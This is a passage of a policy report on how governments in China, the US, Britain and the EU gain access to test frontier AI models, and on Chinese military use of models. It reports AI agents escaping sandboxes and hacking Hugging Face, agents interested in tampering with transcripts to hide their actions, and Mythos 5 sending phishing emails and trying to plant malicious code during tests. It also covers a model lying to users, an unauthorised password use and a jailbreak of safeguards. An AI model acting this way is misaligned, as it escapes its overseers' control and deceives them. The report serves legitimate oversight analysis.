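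DeepSeek's figures may differ from CAISI's because CAISI used some private questions, which a model can't have seen in training, and because labs naturally publish the benchmarks on which they do well. The difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek misled anyone, but it shows why an outside check is useful. A ministry that relied on DeepSeek's own report would have thought V4 Pro was several months more advanced than CAISI did.

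The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July also compared it with GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese lab, Z.ai. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, six steps behind Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations.

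Kimi K3 finished the network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. With so few attempts, a single success is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better measure of Kimi K3's ability. Even an unreliable model can be useful to an attacker, though. If the true rate were 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

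Z.ai overtook Moonshot within weeks. In September, CAISI described Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues compared it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only that spring. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help.

UK AISI found that open models were further behind on some other tasks than they were on its narrow cyber tests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) takes this as a sign that the models generalise less well than their scores suggest. Narrow tests could therefore make a Chinese model look closer to the American frontier than it would be in a real attack.

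Most of these tests began only after the public could use the model.

| Tester | Model | Access | Timing | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Three DeepSeek models, 2025 | Downloaded weights | After release | US government |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosted model | After launch, before the weights came out | Both governments |
| Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October 2026 | Public interface | After release | Nothing from DeepSeek |
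| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, November 2026 | Programming interface | Results three months after release | DeepSeek |
| Alice and Fangcun AI | Tencent Hy4, November 2026 | Not public | Before release | Not public |

### Whether open weights make Chinese labs more transparent

Supporters of open weights argue that Chinese labs are more transparent than their closed American rivals because anyone can examine the Chinese models. Global Times made a version of this argument in its article on Fangcun, noting that outside researchers have limited access to the inner workings of closed systems and more opportunities to scrutinize models with open weights.

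The argument is right about finished models. CAISI could check DeepSeek's claims without DeepSeek's permission, and a university in Brazil could repeat the test next year on exactly the same model. Outsiders can test a closed American model through its ordinary interface, but the developer can change the model at any time, and they need the developer's consent to study its inner workings.

The argument fails for events inside the lab, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows. About 1,200 agents were working on a benchmark of real software flaws when some got out of their sandboxes and eventually hacked into Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents had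 been interested in tampering with their transcripts to hide what they had done.

To reconstruct this, investigators needed records of what the agents did that month. Even a full copy of the model would not have been enough. DeepSeek's paper is the nearest Chinese equivalent, but it describes DeepSeek's own incidents, and no outside group is known to have checked its account against internal logs. OpenAI ultimately gave outsiders a much more detailed account of a failure than any Chinese lab has, although it deserves only limited credit because Hugging Face had gone public first.

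If Heron's developer published the weights in July, testers around the world could find the browser attack within days, but they could not find out about the password incident. An American lab that kept a similar model closed might disclose the password incident but make the browser attack harder to study. A government would learn more about the risk of public misuse from the Chinese lab, and more about the risk of losing control of models during development from the American lab, if that lab chose to disclose the incident.

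The comparison also depends on Chinese labs continuing to publish their models' weights. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private, and the draft export rules could make other labs more cautious. If a Chinese lab released a closed model without a detailed safety report, outsiders would have neither the weights nor the records.

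## How the United States, Britain and the European Union get access

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, but the best American models are closed, so a government has to get access to them from the lab. The United States, Britain and the European Union each do this differently, but the same questions apply to all three: who may ask, by what right, how deep the access goes, when it begins, which dangers it covers, what the public gets to see, and what happens if the lab refuses.

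### CAISI's agreements with the labs

CAISI can test advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI because each company has agreed to it. Asia Society describes the centre as the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. CAISI is not a regulator, so it can recommend changes to a model but can't delay its release. A lab can also end the arrangement.

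The centre is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the head of its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now acting director. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

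In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. It still published its tests of Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September, so the pause seems not to have covered Chinese models. Americans can therefore read their government's findings on Z.ai's latest model but not on the newest ones from OpenAI or Anthropic. This pattern will not persuade Chinese officials that CAISI's reports are neutral.

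Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress inconvenient findings. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money.

### Classified tests for nuclear risk

The US government has tested models more thoroughly for nuclear risks. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to learn whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. An AI company would struggle to test this alone because many of the correct answers are secret and few of its employees could lawfully see them.

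The testers and Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. They are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. When Asia Society reviewed the American system in mid-2026, no other part of the government regularly ran classified tests on frontier models. The nuclear tests, too, depend on Anthropic's cooperation.

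### The executive order of June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, started a second classified process, which assesses models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, decides how good at cyberattacks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and officials can help choose those partners.

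The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first limited release, which may come well before the public one. Suppose Heron's developer were American and planned to give the model to a few banks in June and to everyone in July. Officials could start testing in May and find the browser attack two months before the public launch. They would still be too late to watch Heron use the password in April.

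The order provides for confidentiality and trade secret protection, but doesn't specify whether officials get the weights, a version without safeguards or the lab's internal records. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. It doesn't name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST.

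The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the detailed framework, but it did not release the document, the tests or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. It was still secret a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, outsiders did not know which models it covers, among other things, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

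Some of this secrecy has a reason, because a published threshold could reveal to an adversary what American agencies consider a serious cyber capability. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the tests may need to stay classified. But she points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that a company could work out whether the rules applied to it even though the government's methods of assessment stayed secret.

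The framework has at least one known gap. According to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, it covers closed models and for now exempts those with open weights, although officials said they might include open models that reach the frontier. An American lab could therefore avoid the review by publishing its weights, much as a Chinese lab can avoid the CAC's filing.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

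The executive order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released days earlier. The department's letter arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

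The two sides disagree about what went wrong. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

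The US government and UK AISI had tested Fable's safeguards before its launch. Together with private firms and Anthropic's staff, they had spent thousands of hours on it and found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. The US government had early access to the model, but according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the demonstration that prompted its order reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

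The legal basis is uncertain because the government did not publish it. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used its export control rules, which let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. He believes this was the first time anyone had used such controls to limit access to an AI model. They fit some kinds of access better than others:

- Model weights are the clearest case, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
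- A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they would help someone build tools for cyberattacks.
- Using a model over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access.

An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls the rules a strained fit, partly because a dangerous answer that the model hasn't yet written is hard to treat as an export. Anthropic complied and the department lifted the order on 30 June, so whether the rules fit remains an open question.

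In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for future models, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The last promise could give officials a role in releasing models that Anthropic had not yet built. The public can't check that promise's exact terms because nothing about the case appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

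### Voluntary review or licensing

OpenAI changed its plans within two weeks. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for officials to clear a wider launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing his customers, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

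The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now voluntary in name only, because every lab has seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but others have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published while the ban was still in force, says its author had predicted a compulsory approval system when Trump signed the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

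The description fits the June and July releases well. It is harder to apply to later models, because the framework is secret and a lab that receives a quiet request may never mention it. The United States and China also seem to have moved in opposite directions. Sheehan thinks the CAC's filing began as something like a licence and has loosened into registration, whereas the American review began as voluntary and became stricter within days.

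### The White House accord

By September several American labs had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies should monitor their models for dangers, including hacking and biological and chemical threats, during training and use. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board should then check that the controls work.

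Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no penalties and doesn't oblige companies to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies argues that nobody could prove a breach, because the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord also names no government auditor or common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

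Even so, the accord may have helped outsiders gain access to one lab. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluation groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said this supported its commitments under the accord. Depending on the project, the evaluators can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, and can talk to engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will also see some unreleased models and records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged.

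This access is deeper than any the US government is publicly known to have, and it could uncover something like Heron's use of the password. But the accord may have contributed little to it. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already said they would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The labs choose these evaluators and can restrict or dismiss them, and the government doesn't automatically see what they find.

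In October, CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks its operator's controls. They asked labs to share details of these incidents and of near-misses with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Heron's unauthorised use of a password would probably qualify, but reporting it would be voluntary.

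### California's reporting law

California has had binding rules since 1 January 2026. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out what these large developers must do:

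- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks
- publish a report on a new model's abilities, limits and safety assessments before deploying it
- report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- send that office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

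A company that fails to publish or report as required can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

The quarterly summary is the most unusual duty, because it covers models that a lab is using but hasn't released. California could learn from it in the spring that Heron's developer was worried about the browser attack. But the lab writes the summary, and the emergency office doesn't get the model. The state might never learn of the password incident, because a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls would also count.

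California learned of less serious incidents from OpenAI itself. The company told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The attorney general subpoenaed the company in October and sued it in November for unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI says it has been transparent about the problem and that every major lab has it, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

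### Britain's access by agreement

UK AISI has a larger budget than CAISI but no more power to demand access to models. Labs grant it by agreement, often before release.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much UK AISI can learn from this access. Over four days of cyber tests, AI agents took 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented identities, sent phishing emails and tried to persuade a developer to approve the code, according to Wright. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which UK AISI was testing with the model's cyber filters off, took the other two.

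A tester limited to the ordinary interface, or to a few runs, might never have seen this. If every run had about an 8% chance of going wrong, ten runs would have had a 43% chance of showing nothing unusual.

The agents were also supposed to stay inside the test. UK AISI's security team noticed the activity in outgoing network traffic and contained it within about an hour, but an agent had already contacted real people. Any institute that wants this kind of access, in China or elsewhere, must also be able to contain the models it tests.

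In September, Anthropic decided not to give UK AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. It was the first time a lab had withheld a major model from the institute in this way, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), and Britain had no legal power to require access. The same month, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government give the institute a basis in law.

### The European Union's powers

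Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and require a lab to reduce risks. Article 92 of the Act also allows the Commission to request access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

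The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold than California's SB 53. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and gives the developer extra duties to assess dangers and report serious incidents. The largest Chinese training runs are above this threshold but well below California's. A Chinese lab that offers such a model in Europe should therefore have to follow the EU's rules, even if the weights are open.

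So far, the Commission's known requests have gone to American frontier AI companies. In late August, its AI Office reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they test for cyber risks, prevent unauthorised actions and respond when a model escapes. In October, it then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the labs had changed their risk assessments. Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

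People familiar with the matter expect the Commission to open a formal investigation into each company in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has not yet announced either investigation, and a spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

The investigations may depend on an exemption in the Act for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the escapes because the models were still being tested. A Commission official argues that the rules don't apply during a test but begin to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 55 also gives the Commission some support, since it requires developers to deal with systemic risks from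 a model's development as well as its use. A court may have to decide how the exemption affects the duties in Article 55.

### Binding rules and voluntary promises

A fair argument for the Chinese system is that it doesn't depend on a lab's goodwill. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to give officials test accounts and answer for the results. By contrast, Anthropic could decline to show Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and the signatories of the White House accord could ignore it without penalty. Binding rules also give inspectors something to check, such as the training data that the Chinese police examined in 2026. No public body is responsible for checking whether American companies keep the accord.

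A Chinese lab also knows before launch which regulator it has to satisfy. Anthropic, by contrast, learned on a Friday evening that it needed an export licence under an unpublished standard.

The main reply is that China's binding tests cover the wrong risks, mostly political and social content. UK AISI caught Mythos 5 trying to trick a real developer, even though it has no power over any lab. The CAC, which has power over every public AI service in China, has published nothing comparable. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, also objects that a government that approves models before release can use that power to control their output. Such control is a large part of the filing's purpose in China.

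The reply is convincing about what Chinese officials know today. It is weaker as an argument against binding rules, because SB 53 and the AI Act are binding and deal with catastrophic or systemic risks. China's problem might also be easier to fix than Britain's, since the CAC could revise a technical standard, while Britain would have to pass a law to stop a lab from refusing access.

Voluntary systems sometimes stop a dangerous release. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed the model was good at lying to users. No regulator is reported to have asked for this. But OpenAI set its own standard and could have released the model anyway.

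### The four systems compared

The table covers each system as it stood in early December 2026.

| Question | China | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | CAC; police and security services | CAISI, NSA and the Energy Department; California | UK AISI | European Commission's AI Office |
| By what right? | Filing rules; intelligence and data laws | Agreements; state law in California | Agreements | AI Act |
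| How deep? | Test accounts; in principle, anything the security services request | Some safeguards off; classified nuclear tests; written reports to California | Some safeguards off | Written answers so far; model and source code if needed |
| When? | Before a public launch; any time for the security services | Up to 30 days before release to partners; quarterly reports in California | Often before release | After a model reaches the market; earlier access disputed |
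| Which risks? | Mostly political and social content | Mainly cyber and nuclear; catastrophic risks in California | Cyberattacks, safeguards and agents' behaviour | Systemic risks |
| What is published? | Names of approved services | CAISI's tests of Chinese models; labs' own reports under SB 53 | Some evaluations and incident reports | Little beyond the existence of requests |
| What if a lab refuses? | No public launch; possible penalties | No formal federal penalty; fines in California | Nothing | Fines and possible limits on sale |

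China's entry for depth combines the CAC's routine but shallow access with much deeper access that the security services could demand if they suspected something. A lab could therefore complete the filing without ever getting a request from the security services.

The American entry on refusal reflects the law more than the likely consequences. A lab that declined the 30-day review would not violate the executive order. But Anthropic lost access to its market for 19 days after what Sacks described as a refusal to fix or withdraw a model, and another lab would have to consider that risk. The threat is strongest for closed models, which a lab can still withdraw.

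The EU has the clearest legal powers of the three Western systems, but it may be the last to learn about a new model. If an American lab kept Heron on its own network from March to July, the Commission probably could not intervene under its own reading of the Act. The password incident affected only the lab, so it would not meet the test, which requires that a model escape and affect the EU market. Meanwhile, California might receive a summary of the risks, and UK AISI might have the model itself if the lab agreed.

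Britain's access also depends partly on the US government. The order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which on its face included UK AISI's British staff. Conner asks whether the secret American framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a lab could be barred from giving UK AISI a model to test even if it were willing to.

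## Military use and the prospect of a merged national project

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to use some of the labs' models for hacking, intelligence and command, so it has its own reasons to find out what they can do. Part of its purchasing is public, and the published notices contain plenty of evidence that military units want DeepSeek's models, but much less that they work with the company.

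### What the army has asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 unclassified requests for AI products that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes, and none were for major weapons systems. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found 2,090 AI contracts with a published value from the same two years, worth $535.5 million in total, or about $256,000 each on average.

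Later requests name particular models. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range that could use DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

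A US congressional investigation found more such notices, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). One from October 2024 called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. Another, from January 2026, sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

The PLA strongly prefers DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated their use and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports dozens of documents from a six-month period that asked for DeepSeek. These are still a tiny share of the notices on the purchasing site, which posts around 25,000 a day.

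Although a tender is good evidence that a unit wanted a product, it is weak evidence that the unit has it. The congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed existed. The public notices also leave out classified purchases, which would probably include the most serious hacking work.

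Official statements provide little further evidence. Xi has urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its term for bringing AI into warfare, but the defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about DeepSeek. The clearest endorsement came from a senior engineer in the state aircraft industry who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. He said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research.

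### What military researchers say about the models

Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have claimed that DeepSeek's design uses about 40% less energy in training than GPT-4-class models. They also recommend it for electronic warfare, where it could combine radar, satellite and drone data for a commander.

Others in the PLA have doubts. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army artillery academy who consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones. The experts prefer the "more compact" V3 but warn that it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. But R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3. Either the experts or those reporting their views have misunderstood the models, which is a reason to be cautious about treating military papers as evidence of expertise. Defence institutes' evaluations also relied on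 small samples.

Still, military research on released models is a kind of state testing. Some military researchers have studied how DeepSeek behaves when it chooses targets, which the CAC's filing doesn't cover. If the PLA has built the Anhui cyber range, it has a facility where it could measure how well a released model attacks a network.

### Downloading a model and working with its lab

A military unit can do all of this without DeepSeek's help, because it can run the published weights on its own closed network. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model would cost a few thousand dollars of computing, and the lab might never know who had done it.

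Chinese military researchers have even used closed American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents on training domestic systems with the outputs of American models, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. One PLA unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks. DeepSeek's name in a tender is weak evidence that the company works for the PLA, just as this use of GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that OpenAI does.

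The contracts for DeepSeek-based tools have mostly gone to private companies that assemble systems from other firms' parts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a company in China's coal belt with 266 employees. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year because it had submitted false bidding documents, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). A supplier like this can install a model but is unlikely to know the results of DeepSeek's own safety tests.

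Some evidence, mostly about Zhipu, suggests closer contact with a lab. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Four Zhipu founders also did research in a project part-funded by an institute that Britain's MI5 considers close to an intelligence service, according to Seyfferth's *Bloomberg* (2026), a German summary of the news agency's report. We can learn little about Zhipu's models today from the founders' past funding.

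Also in August, Zhipu, under its Z.ai name, warned the public about GLM-5.3's hacking skills. If the visitors came to discuss that model, part of the army may have heard about it directly from the lab, possibly before anyone else outside the lab. The timing could equally be a coincidence. But such a channel would give the PLA something it can't download, such as the lab's test results or a model still in development.

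### Military-civil fusion

American officials often attribute such links to military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies. It grew out of a programme Deng Xiaoping introduced in 1978 that encouraged military-linked state companies to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence agenda. It is meant to move civilian technology into the PLA and to let more companies compete for military contracts. McFaul and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two AI contracts reported no state ownership, although state companies and defence-linked institutes still dominated the top of the list. They couldn't tell whether the policy had caused this. The policy also doesn't show that any particular lab works for the army. Beijing has used the term less in public in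 recent years.

### The American restriction lists

The US government has put several of the developers on two lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List stops a company from buying certain American technology without a licence. The Pentagon's 1260H List names what it considers Chinese military companies. Being on the 1260H List at first mainly hurt a company's reputation, but Congress has since tied restrictions on Pentagon contracts to the list, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

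| Organisation | List | Date added |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Entity List | January 2025 |
| Tencent | 1260H | 2025 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Entity List | March 2025 |
| Alibaba | 1260H | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 1260H | June 2026 |

The Commerce Department said Zhipu's research helped modernise China's military, and it listed the Beijing academy over work on large models and chips for defence. Both organisations say there is no factual basis for their listing.

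Zhipu's blacklisting may not have cut it off from American chips. World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI* reports that a private intelligence firm told CNN that Zhipu seems to train largely on Nvidia hardware, possibly through a Chinese cloud provider. CNN could not confirm which chips these were or whether Zhipu's access was legal. Zhipu says in its prospectus that it has bought no export-controlled Nvidia chips since August 2023. Both accounts could be true if Zhipu rents the chips.

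Alibaba denies any military ties and sued in June. In October a judge blocked a rule that had kept Pentagon contractors from sharing lobbyists with the company, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Alibaba remains on the Pentagon's list for now because the court wants to examine the Pentagon's evidence first, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*. In February the Pentagon posted a version of the list naming Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it minutes later without explanation, according to Fortune (2026).

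A listing is an accusation by a government that may hold secret evidence. It has legal force, but it doesn't establish that the army has access to a lab's unreleased models.

### The argument for a merged national project

Some people worry that Beijing will combine its labs into one secret state project. They argue that the government would have few companies to deal with, since only seven to eleven are near the frontier, all in four cities. The argument also depends on four premises: the state can compel the labs, it can pool their people and chips, the merged project would be stronger than the separate labs, and China's leaders want such a project.

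The first premise is the most secure. Founders such as Liang Wenfeng have kept outside investors from gaining voting rights, but that doesn't protect them from the state. A government that could undo Meta's purchase of Manus and make labs dismantle their offshore companies could almost certainly order a merger. Getting good work from the researchers afterwards would be harder, because even if officials hold a researcher's passport, they can't easily tell whether the researcher is short of ideas or withholding them.

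Local governments would have reasons to object to a merger. Shanghai and Shenzhen have backed laboratories of their own, and cities have put money into companies they expect to create local jobs. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. A single project would benefit one or two places and disappoint the others. Beijing can overrule a province, so delay and bargaining are more likely than outright refusal.

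### Pooling the people and the chips

The researchers would be easier to bring together than the companies' rivalry suggests. According to WireScreen, 16 people on a list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its research laboratory in Beijing. The labs also read one another's papers and build on one another's published models. But this sharing also weakens the case for a merger, because the labs already exchange much of what they know.

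The best argument for pooling is that it would put more chips behind a single model. Based on ChinaTalk's estimate, all AI training in China uses about 4×10^26 operations a year. A merged project could use half of this for one run of 2×10^26, ten times the size of the largest Chinese runs so far. But Luong estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, used 5×10^26, which is more than China's training compute for a whole year.

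The state also could not gather all the chips in one place, because some are overseas. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, while other labs combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware, the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Since 19 November, an American rule has restricted the large-scale supply of advanced computing from certain overseas centres to Chinese companies. Some operators need permission by February 2027 to continue, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case. It would find it easy to refuse permission to supply a lab that had just joined a secret state project.

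The same rule makes pooling resources within China more attractive. A person familiar with Moonshot said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could take more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can't, Beijing may have to decide which labs get the remaining Nvidia chips, and a few labs could end up with most of them even without a planned merger.

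### Whether one lab would be stronger

A merged project would benefit from a larger training run, but it would end the competition between labs that has served China well. An official choosing a single research director in 2024 might well have picked someone from Baidu, and the lead among Chinese open models has changed several times since 2025.

Beijing's military policy also counts against the premise. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA has turned to commercial firms because China's state defence companies have struggled to develop the technology for AI-enabled warfare. Turning those firms into another state company would be an odd response to that problem. The best counterexample is China's nuclear weapons programme of the 1960s, which succeeded under central control. But its scientists knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how one worked, whereas AI labs are still finding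 out which methods will matter in two years.

### What China's leaders want

The last premise has the least support. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a tool, not to reach artificial general intelligence. The State Council's "AI+" plan, adopted in August 2025, organises AI policy around widespread adoption. According to RAND, Beijing wants a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 that adds more than $1 trillion in value to other industries. A secret project would divert chips and researchers from this work and would presumably end the open releases that have spread Chinese models around the world.

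The labs' leaders don't all share these priorities. Brookings names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about general intelligence. Leaders can also change their minds, particularly after a shock. If an American model seriously damaged Chinese networks, the economic plans of 2025 would be a poor guide to Beijing's response.

Having only a few labs would make a merger easier to carry out, but it gives the leadership no reason to want one. On present evidence, a full merger is unlikely in the next year or two. A more limited project, in which the state gives one or two labs scarce chips and a classified task, is considerably more plausible and would be harder for outsiders to detect.

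### The Pentagon and the American labs

On the public record, the US military has closer formal ties to American frontier labs than the PLA has to Chinese ones. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The maximum value of one of these contracts is more than a third of the combined value of the 2,090 PLA contracts described above, but the Pentagon may spend less than the maximum, and the comparison excludes the PLA's classified contracts.

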